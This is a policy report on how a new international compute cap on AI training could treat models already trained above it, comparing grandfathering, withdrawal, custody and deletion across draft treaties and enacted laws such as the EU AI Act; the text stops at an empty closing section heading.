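# Keeping, Withdrawing or Deleting AI Models Trained Above a New Compute Cap

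## What does a training cap leave undecided about existing models?

A compute cap is a legal ceiling on the total computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Some proposed international agreements on AI include one to stop or slow the development of systems more capable than today's. The cap applies to future training, but developers have already trained dozens of models above the lowest ceilings under discussion, and those models will still exist when a cap takes effect. Someone must then decide whether their owners may keep, run, improve or transfer them.

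### Training, weights and inference

Today's AI models consist mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers by passing enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusting the weights in small steps. The result is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running it, whether to answer a question or to write a program, is called inference.

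Pretraining gives a model its general knowledge. In post-training, developers then train it further, by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the successes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems and write code. Post-training can improve a model a great deal with little computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler say fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the pretraining compute, and cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers can also build on a finished model through distillation, in which they train a new model on the old one's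 outputs and the new model acquires part of the old one's ability.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The count is a total, like the distance a car has driven, not a speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

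Proposals cap training compute because regulators can know it early. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They would prefer a limit based on what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy. Developers can estimate compute in advance and calculate it easily, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out chips can check it. Heim and Koessler, who make this case in detail, nevertheless recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention. A cap relies on compute more heavily than they advise, because they oppose using compute alone to decide which restrictions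 apply to a model.

Much of this argument doesn't apply to a model that already exists, since evaluators can test the model itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, warns that models trained at larger scale may have dangerous abilities that evaluations fail to detect. But compute is a poor substitute for testing here, because the ability that a given amount of compute can produce changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after a training run of roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the trend held, a developer three years later could match it with a twenty-seventh of that, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below MIRI's ceiling. A rule that withdrew every model above the ceiling would then remove GPT-4 but still allow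 someone to train an equally capable model.

### What a ban on training does not reach

A training cap leaves undecided whether people may store, run, modify or copy a model that has already been trained. A rule has to deal with each of these separately, because allowing one need not mean allowing the others. A government could let a company run its model but not sell the weights, or keep the weights but not run the model.

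A cap most obviously needs an extra clause to cover the modification of existing models. Without one, a developer could resume training an old model and argue that no new run had begun. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting any training on a model that predates their agreement as post-training, which has its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. A limit on further training of the old model would not cover distillation, in which the developer uses the old model's outputs to train a new model that may stay under the cap.

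A training cap does not limit the use of existing models. A single request takes far less computation than training did, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that inference for a widely used model can come to exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Scher and colleagues argue that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control inference as well, with more invasive measures than their draft contains. Their plan therefore works only if the cap takes effect before anyone trains such a model.

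Most of the detailed work on enforcement concerns chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals and studies. Its tables list inspectors and cameras in data centres, export controls, licences for developers and users, satellite surveillance and whistleblower protection, but no measures for the stored weights of existing models. This is partly because the paper is about hardware controls, but a weights file needs no data centre until someone wants to run it.

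### How many models are there?

The number of existing models above the cap depends heavily on where the cap is set. The table counts them at four levels. Only 10^24 comes from a proposed ban, which MIRI drafted. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 to trigger duties such as notification and testing, and a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked used 10^26 for the same purpose. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model at 10^27 before June 2027. Most of the counts come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a large public database of AI models.

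| Training compute | Known models above this level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 (Scher and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, with entries up to mid-2025 (Epoch AI) | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1-405B |
| 10^26 FLOP | At least 2 by mid-2026, and 1 doubtful case (Epoch AI) | Grok-3, Grok 4; Claude Opus 4 is doubtful |
| 10^27 FLOP | None publicly known by mid-2026 (Epoch AI) | The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 |

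These are minimums, and the figures for the two lower levels are well over a year old. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it believed were under 10^25, but it could not rule out that they were above it. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it, sometimes from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It labels its least certain estimates "speculative", meaning accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is one of these. The best guess is 1.5 × 10^26, but the plausible range starts at 5 × 10^25, so under a 10^26 cap nobody outside Anthropic could say whether the model was legally an "existing model" or simply a permitted one.

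The totals also depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Counting every variant separately would produce a much longer list. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute either. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

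Each year of delay adds to the number of models already trained above a cap. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. That projection may prove too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, backslashN (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models for the most part used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. The largest of them may still be above that line. But if the statement holds for other developers too, a cap at 10^26 would not affect many of the strongest current models, because training them would remain legal.

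### The options, from mildest to most severe

1. Free use. Owners may run, improve, sell and publish the model as before.
2. Use without further training. The model stays in service as it was on the cut-off date, the date that decides whether a model counts as existing or as a breach. A workable rule would probably allow small adjustments, as MIRI's draft does, and would have to say whether distillation is allowed.
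3. Restricted use. Only certain people may run the model, or only for certain purposes, perhaps with monitoring. Owners may not pass the weights on.
4. Withdrawal with the weights stored. Access ends, but the owner keeps the file and could put the model back in service.
5. Custody by a third party. Some other body holds the weights, or seals the machines that store them, so that the owner cannot restart the model alone.
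6. Deletion. Everyone known to have a copy destroys it. Getting the model back would mean training it again, which the cap forbids.

Grandfathering, the usual term for exempting what already exists from a new rule, covers the options from free use to restricted use. Rollback means taking existing models out of use, and withdrawal is its mildest form. Custody does not have a fixed place on this scale, because a custodian could lock the weights away or run the model for approved users, which for those users would be milder than withdrawal. A government could also choose different options for different models, such as leaving an old, well-tested model in service while requiring the deletion of a newer one that failed its safety tests.

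### Closed, internal and open-weight models

What a government can actually choose depends on who holds the weights.

The first case is a closed model that a company serves to customers, such as GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. The weights stay on servers that the company controls or rents, and customers only send requests and receive answers. All six options are open. The company can switch the model off for everyone at once, which also means that everyone who built something on it loses it at the same time. The remaining doubt is whether a backup survives, because customers can see only that the service has ended.

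Other models are never released. A reply under backslashN's post, for example, refers to unreleased models in the chart that Kaplan published. Withdrawing such a model would take nothing away from the public, but the authorities would have to know that it exists, and Epoch AI's counts cover only models that developers have disclosed. A rule about models "on the market" would not cover unreleased ones. Their owners could keep using them for research or to train smaller models, and nobody outside would see any change. An international agreement would need owners to declare these models, and other countries would need some reason to believe the declarations.

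The developers of open-weight models such as Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B have published the weights for anyone to download, so an order to the developer covers only the developer's own copy. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using such models, and aim instead to prevent large modifications, which take many chips. The largest cluster their draft would leave unmonitored is 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By their arithmetic, this cluster can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At that rate it would reach the ceiling on post-training in a little over ten weeks, so a determined group could do a good deal of work on a published model without being monitored.

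A model can also change category when a laboratory releases an internal model to customers or publishes the weights of a closed one. Of these two changes, only publishing the weights is irreversible.

Exempting existing models leaves in place whatever danger they pose when the cap takes effect. It also rewards whoever trained first, because the owner of an exempt model keeps something that nobody else may now build. In an international agreement, countries as well as companies would have that advantage. Besides American and Chinese developers, only Mistral of France and Aramco of Saudi Arabia appear in Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Any other government that signed a cap at that level with a full exemption would be accepting that its own companies could not train models like those the listed developers already had. Rollback would remove the advantage, but it would also take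 working systems away from the people who use them and the firms that paid for them. A company that serves a closed model can obey an order to withdraw it, while published weights may be impossible to recall, so a rule written to treat all existing models alike could remove the closed ones and leave the open ones in circulation.

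## What do the proposed treaties say about existing models?

Whether a draft treaty covers existing models depends largely on which activities it bans. A ban on training does not affect models that are already trained. Possession and use are ongoing, so a ban on either applies to every model above the cap, regardless of when it was trained. Two published drafts both set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, but one would let a company continue selling access to GPT-4, while the other would forbid the company from keeping the model's weights.

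### MIRI's draft agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted allows people to run older models because it does not ban this, though no article expressly permits it. The notes to the draft confirm that this is deliberate by listing "running old models" among the permitted activities of a monitored data centre, with current versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as an example. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states explicitly that people may continue to use models from before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and may post-train them up to a limit.

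The draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. Article II extends this cap to existing models by counting as post-training "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force", including resumed pretraining on new data.

Because the allowance is a fixed amount, it is a smaller share of the original training compute for larger models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its owner could add about 3% to that. The share is 0.5% for GPT-4 and 0.02% for Grok 4. Heim and Koessler put ordinary fine-tuning at around 1% of the original training compute. At that rate, DeepSeek could go on fine-tuning V3 more or less as usual, while OpenAI would reach the limit halfway through a comparable job on GPT-4.

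The draft sets a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP for post-training old models. Anyone who wants to exceed it must report the code and data beforehand, wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques from an approved list. Post-training below the threshold needs no approval, so a company could still make small adjustments to an old model for its own purposes. Changes that leave the weights as they are, such as better prompts, don't count as training. Scher and colleagues accept that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on some critical test, and they would have the agreement's technical body watch for such discoveries. The limit applies to a single run, and the draft has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model, so it is uncertain how well the limit would work.

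MIRI's definition restarts the compute count for an old model at zero and gives it a lower cap, so its owner can still do some further training, such as correcting a harmful behaviour that users have discovered. Under a stricter definition that also counted the original training, GPT-4 would start far above the cap, and its owner could not legally train it any further, even to make such a correction.

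Scher and colleagues justify the post-training rule on the grounds that governments can prevent large modifications of open-weight models but not their use. This explains the exemption for DeepSeek-V3, but not the exemption for existing closed models, which their owners could withdraw at any time.

There are two other reasons for keeping closed models. The first is that MIRI believes today's frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". Its main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, and it does not think current models come close. The second reason is political. Scher and colleagues describe their agreement as a balance between what would work best and what governments might accept, and one of its aims is to preserve the safe use of existing models. They considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make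 them, which would also have withdrawn most closed models, since these need large numbers of chips to serve their users. A country that broke the agreement might then have needed a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss.

According to the notes on Article VII, the models that existed in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough that merely running them would speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A government that adopted the draft today would have to make that judgement again for the models now in use.

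Scher and colleagues say governments would have to control inference if a model were catastrophically dangerous to run or could do much of the work of AI research. A model that could do this research might find more efficient training methods and so make up for the compute lost to the cap. Scher and colleagues expect inference to be much harder to monitor than training. An inspector may be able to confirm that a data centre is not training anything new without knowing what the models there are working on.

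If an exempt model did turn out to be dangerous, the draft offers few ways to deal with it. Article I forbids anyone to deploy a superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so the exemption has an outer limit, though an extreme one. Short of that, the gaps are considerable:

- The technical body may test models that come out of declared training or post-training. An old model that its owner leaves unchanged falls outside this power.
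- The body's director-general may change the compute thresholds at once in an emergency, for thirty days. A lower threshold restricts training, so the old model would keep running.
- After a breach, the agreement's Executive Council may order more monitoring or restrictions, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. But the owner of an exempt model has not committed a breach by running it.

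Members could amend the agreement to withdraw such a model, but only by consensus of the Executive Council. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either government could veto a withdrawal. Companies in those two countries own nearly all the known models above 10^25 FLOP.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines post-training the same way but has a different council. The council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. It decides most matters by majority, so it could tighten the limit on old models over the objections of the country that owned them.

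### Who gets the benefit of MIRI's exemption?

Even members could run old models only under certain conditions. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a declared facility open to inspection, though they would still own them. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, even if they had only been running an old model. Smaller clusters would be exempt from these rules. MIRI's *Summary*, a later and shorter account with the same thresholds, compares a 16-chip cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory, so such a laboratory could keep running an open-weight model without supervision.

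Countries outside the agreement would face tighter limits. Scher and colleagues would let only members operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. In their notes, they add that members could also refuse outsiders access to models over the internet. A member that wants to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to help certify that it will be unable to deploy dangerous systems. The draft counts "systems above the Agreement thresholds" as dangerous, which, read literally, includes existing models above those thresholds. A company could lawfully serve an old model for years and then have to stop because its government was leaving.

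This withdrawal clause is the closest thing in the draft to a rollback, but it applies to hardware. The departing country must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, but no one has to delete any weights. The country could therefore keep all its model weights and still run an open-weight model on a cluster of up to 16 H100s.

A model counts as existing if its developer finished it before the cut-off date, which is the day the agreement enters into force. The draft has no rule for a training run still under way on that day. The developer would presumably have to halt the run, but would already have saved copies of the partly trained model. If such a copy counts as an AI "created before" the agreement, the developer may keep it, run it and train it for another 10^23 FLOP. This cut-off date also gives developers the whole period of negotiation and ratification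 to finish larger models.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, to show that states have accepted limits below what they already had. The treaty is a reasonable precedent for a low cap, but it is also a precedent for scrapping existing stock, which MIRI's draft would not require.

### Miotti's ban on possession

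Two years before MIRI's draft, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same threshold with a much broader ban. Article II would oblige each member state to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the treaty's Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP. The threshold applies to the compute used to develop a system, regardless of when it was trained. GPT-4's training exceeded it, so once the treaty bound the United States, the government would have to forbid OpenAI from serving GPT-4 to customers or keeping it in storage.

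The bans would affect almost everyone who holds a model. The ban on deployment would close the services that companies sell, and the ban on use would apply to their customers and to a laboratory that runs an unreleased model for its own research. The ban on transfer would cover selling weights, publishing them or passing on a copy. The ban on possession would cover backups, unreleased models, and the copies of open-weight models that people have on their own machines. A company that withdrew a model but stored the weights would still break this rule. Having another company in a member state hold the weights would also break the rule, because that company would then possess the model. The treaty calls for negotiations on an international agency that would study powerful AI systems. The agency could conceivably take over the weights, but Miotti has no provision for this.

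On its face, then, the treaty requires something close to deletion, but Miotti sets no deadline or method for it and no way to check that it has been done. Members would have to report where they have large concentrations of advanced chips, but would not have to declare their existing models. Article IV, on emergency plans, is the only part that mentions withdrawing a model. It lists cutting off access to a model's application programming interface (API), the connection through which other programs use the model, as one way to stop a dangerous model from spreading. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so the first two members would have two months to remove every copy held by companies, universities and private individuals, or be in breach on the first day.

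Miotti may not have intended the treaty to ban possession. The paper's abstract and its opening summary of Article II both describe the compute cap as a ban on "development", and neither mentions possession. But states would sign the article itself, and its wording covers possession clearly enough.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion paper from the same autumn, adds to the doubt. It recommends the same cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it describes as "around the size of ChatGPT", but its cap prohibits only development. The only exception is a proposed multinational consortium, which could develop larger systems in a secure facility. The paper also recommends that governments set up and practise using what it calls a kill switch, a set of arrangements for quickly halting a training run or withdrawing a deployed model. In one suggested drill, officials would contact OpenAI and take ChatGPT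 out of service for a few minutes.

Such a drill makes sense only if ChatGPT is normally in service. *Taking control* treats GPT-4 as a current system, and GPT-4's training compute was about twenty times the proposed cap. So the paper seems to leave existing models in use until a regulator sees an emergency, whereas the treaty would make the same models illegal. A government that wanted to follow Miotti's proposals would have to choose between these two approaches.

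Whether a treaty restricts training or bans possession matters more as the cap changes. Miotti expects members to lower the thresholds over time, at conferences held at least once a year, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. Under MIRI's draft, a lower threshold would restrict future training but leave finished models in place. Under a ban on possession, each reduction would outlaw more finished models, including some that developers had trained in compliance with the treaty.

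Lowering the threshold could also outlaw old models because of advances that mainly affect new ones. Members might cut the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP because better training methods had made a new model of that size as capable as one ten times larger used to be. A model trained several years earlier with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would then become illegal too, although those methods had not improved it. Better prompting might have improved it somewhat, as Miotti mentions, but the case for the lower cap would rest mainly on what new models could do. A treaty could avoid this by holding each model to the threshold in force when it was trained, but Miotti's has no such rule.

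The treaty has a second tier that runs from 10^21 FLOP up to the Moratorium Threshold. Anyone who develops or uses a system in this range must show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and external audits. Because the duty covers use as well as development, it would also apply to existing models. Firms could keep using them but would have new obligations from the day the treaty took effect.

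### A cap above every known model

A cap can also be high enough that no existing model exceeds it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AI that matches or surpasses people across the board, proposes such a cap on training. The United States would pause training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP and press other countries to do the same, but could lift the pause if they refused. Within about a year, companies operating in the United States would also have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

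As of mid-2026, Epoch AI knew of no model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. As far as outsiders can tell, then, a cap at this level would not require anyone to give up an existing model, and negotiators could sign without first agreeing on grandfathering. But developers could keep training models as large as today's, and even somewhat larger, so the cap would not help a country that considered today's models too dangerous.

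As well as the training limit, Aguirre calls for a hard cap on the computation used to run AI, so that systems cannot work too quickly. The cap would be enforced through the law and through security features built into chips. It would apply to a model of any age. An old model that ran too fast would be in breach, but its owner could comply by slowing it down and keep the weights. This is a form of restricted use, and one of the inference controls that MIRI's draft leaves out.

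Aguirre would require extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before both the development and deployment of the most capable and dangerous systems. He would also hold developers liable for harm even without proof of negligence (strict liability) if their systems combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. If lawmakers applied strict liability to models already in service, an owner might voluntarily withdraw a risky model to avoid paying damages.

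### The proposals compared

The table shows what each proposal would mean for a model that already exists.

| Proposal | Cap on new training | Running | Modifying | Possessing | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Allowed; under inspection on clusters larger than 16 H100s | Up to 10^23 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 | No restriction on stored weights | Use continues; large modifications banned |
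| Miotti, treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Banned | No separate rule, but use and possession are banned | Banned | Banned like any other copy; no plan for recall |
| Miotti, *Taking control* | 10^24 FLOP | Apparently allowed, with emergency withdrawal | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Subject to a separate cap on operation | No known model above the cap | No known model above the cap | No known model above the cap |

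Only the proposals that would leave existing models in service explain how officials would enforce their rules. MIRI's draft has whole articles on inspectors, chip registers and approved training methods, and even *Taking control* describes its drills in some detail. The one text that bans possession has no procedure for giving up a model. Neither treaty text states how an owner should delete weights, who would confirm the deletion, or whether the owner would receive compensation.

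A government that favoured grandfathering could adopt MIRI's definition of post-training almost unchanged, though it would be wise to add a rule for unfinished training runs and a power to withdraw individual models. For rollback, a government could copy only one article from the proposed treaties and would have to write the rest of the rules itself.

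## What do enacted AI laws do with models already on the market?

None of the main AI laws in force caps training compute. Legislators have faced the milder problem of what to require of models and products already on sale when new rules took effect. The European Union's AI Act covers this in the most detail. It gives older general-purpose models extra time to comply and exempts many older products until someone redesigns them. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also had the power to have individual models taken off the market.

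### Extra time for general-purpose models

Under *Article 111* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider is whoever develops a model and offers it under their own name. A general-purpose model is one that can do many tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

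Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

A provider can do all of this for a model it finished years ago. The Commission does not require providers to retrain older models, or make them unlearn data, if this is impossible or if recovering information about the training data would be disproportionately hard. They only have to disclose and justify the gap. An old model can therefore stay on the market after the 2027 deadline with its weights unchanged.

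The cut-off depends on when a provider first offered the model in the EU, not on when it was trained. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B on 5 August 2025 and missed the cut-off by three days, although it must have trained the model earlier. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, came out in July 2025 and so has until 2027 to comply. A compute cap with this kind of cut-off would give developers a reason to release unfinished or poorly tested models so that they count as existing models. MIRI's draft uses the date of creation, which avoids that incentive but is harder for outsiders to check.

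Later versions of an old model also get the extra time, because the European Commission treats whatever a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this reading, DeepSeek could release a heavily post-trained version of V3 in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to produce the paperwork. This concession is small when the duty is mostly to document and test. Under a compute cap, the same definition would let owners keep improving exempt models without limit, unless the cap limited post-training separately, as MIRI's draft does.

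It was less clear what would happen when one company modified another's model. Shortly before the guidelines came out, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that every modified version of an old model should share its extra time to comply. A company that adapts a model can hardly document an architecture that the original developer has not yet had to describe. The firm added that a company could otherwise be sued over a small adjustment while the original developer was still protected.

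The European Commission set a threshold high enough to exclude most of these cases. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, and even then the company only has to document its own changes. For GPT-4, one-third is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seventy times what MIRI's draft would allow anyone to add to an old model.

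California's legislature chose an even higher threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the bill would have treated a covered model as a new model if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI used less compute than that to train GPT-4.

The EU's method of counting compute would also cause trouble for a cap. Providers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. But when they distil a new model from an old one, they need not count the compute used to train the old one. A provider that distilled a model from Grok 4 would not have to count any of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

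### Products that are exempt until they change

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on models. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as remote biometric identification and some safety components of regulated products. A high-risk system that was on the market before these rules begin to apply can stay on sale indefinitely without complying, unless its design changes significantly. The main exception is for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

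The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, kept the 2027 deadline for general-purpose models but widened this exemption for older high-risk systems. The cut-off for those systems used to be 2 August 2026. It is now the day the high-risk rules start to apply, which the same law postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Companies therefore gained 16 or 24 more months to sell systems that the rules may never cover. If negotiators let a compute cap's cut-off date move with its starting date, postponing the cap would likewise give companies more time to release models that it may never cover.

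The Omnibus also clarified that once a company has lawfully sold a single unit of a system before the cut-off, it may keep selling identical units without new certification. This makes sense for a manufacturer with a production line, but a weights file costs almost nothing to copy, so a similar rule in a compute cap would let the owner of an exempt model install it in any number of new data centres. A government that wanted to freeze the use of old models at its current level would need to limit the amount of inference as well as changes to the models.

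Companies that had image, audio, video or text generators on the market before 2 August 2026 got a much shorter extension of four months to start marking the output as machine-made. That deadline passed on 2 December 2026.

### The power to remove a model

The Commission's power to act against a particular general-purpose model became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, it may request a provider to do any of the following, where "necessary and appropriate":

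- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. It calls restriction, withdrawal and recall the most extreme measures available.

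The Commission seems likely to use its formal powers rarely. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its answer to a question about what would change in August, officials call informal compliance talks their "first tool of choice" and say these will continue as before. The formal powers are for cases in which talks are not enough.

Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine providers that refuse up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that earned much more than that from a model might prefer to pay. The Commission has stronger powers over products. If the same corporate group makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies with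 an order to correct the product. There are exceptions for some sectors with their own regulators.

*Article 3* of the Act (also in the European Commission's online text) defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from the businesses and authorities using it, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal therefore stops new supply, while cutting off existing customers is closer to recall. Both definitions refer to AI systems, but Article 93 applies the words to models without redefining them.

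The difference between withdrawal and recall matters most for open-weight models. Taking down the developer's own download page would count as withdrawal, but a recall would have to reach copies on other people's machines. The difference matters little for a closed model, because the company supplies the service anew with every request.

Neither definition requires anyone to delete weights. Both concern supply in the EU, so a company could comply while keeping the weights, using the model for its own research and selling access in other countries. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes an unreleased model while its developer uses it only for research, development or prototyping.

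Providers of models released before the rules applied have until August 2027 to comply, which complicates the Commission's power to remove those models. Until then, the providers have no duties to breach, so these models have the least legal exposure, and the Commission would probably struggle to justify withdrawing GPT-4 for non-compliance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), advises providers to work out which of their models are already open to enforcement and to document the reasoning.

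### American, South Korean and Chinese rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, so a model already in service doesn't need a report if it is left unchanged. Other duties apply regardless of a model's age. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely.

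South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but its safety duties apply throughout a system's life, including its continued operation. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the Act's first year.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public, even if the model behind it is old. They do not cover a laboratory that uses a model only internally. A provider that discovers its service producing illegal content must stop the output and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Under a compute cap, that training would require a post-training allowance like the one in MIRI's draft.

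The United States has no comparable federal law. State laws such as SB 53 and RAISE make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such laws were no longer enough. He compared the most advanced models to aircraft and argued that these models should have to pass technical tests. If a model fails, he wrote, its release "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

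"Reversed" would cover models already in use, but Amodei's outline of Anthropic's legislative proposal is narrower than his argument. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks. The outline doesn't mention withdrawing a model after release, and the compute threshold determines only which models need testing.

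How useful such a power would be for existing models depends on who bears the burden of proof. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft because the manufacturer hasn't shown that it is safe. If a law instead required the government to prove that a model was about to cause a catastrophe, that would be especially hard to do for a model already in service, because its owner could point to, say, a year of use by millions of people without one.

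### Why a compute cap cannot simply copy these rules

These laws give existing models and products more time to comply, exempt them until they are modified, or provide for removing them case by case. None of these approaches removes every model above a certain size.

Delayed compliance only makes sense if the owner can eventually comply. OpenAI can write the documentation for GPT-4 in 2027, but it can't reduce the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it. If a treaty banned the use of models above a cap and gave owners two years to comply, they could comply only by switching the models off. The two years would still give customers time to move their work elsewhere.

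Exempting existing models until they are modified is grandfathering, so it is a precedent for keeping old models. Governments could adapt it to a cap fairly easily if they replaced the EU's vague "significant changes" with a numerical threshold, as MIRI has done.

An authority can take models out of service case by case, but it needs reasons specific to each model. To remove all 33 models that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would have to justify 33 decisions, and some of the models would probably be acceptable.

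The AI Act uses training compute as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler advise, rather than as a cap. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to warrant additional duties, but these end if the provider convinces the European Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also impose the duties on a smaller model with similar abilities or impact. The standard for "most advanced" rises as the field progresses, so the provider of an ageing model could argue that newer ones have overtaken it. Under Miotti's treaty, by contrast, old models would become illegal as members lowered the threshold.

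The AI Act's bans on particularly harmful practices remove whole categories of AI, regardless of when a system came onto the market (European Commission, 2025). Since 2 December 2026 these bans have covered systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also cover general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. But a provider can keep a general image generator on the market by adding adequate safeguards, and the European Parliament and Council state that the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical capabilities.

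## Are the deployed models dangerous enough to withdraw?

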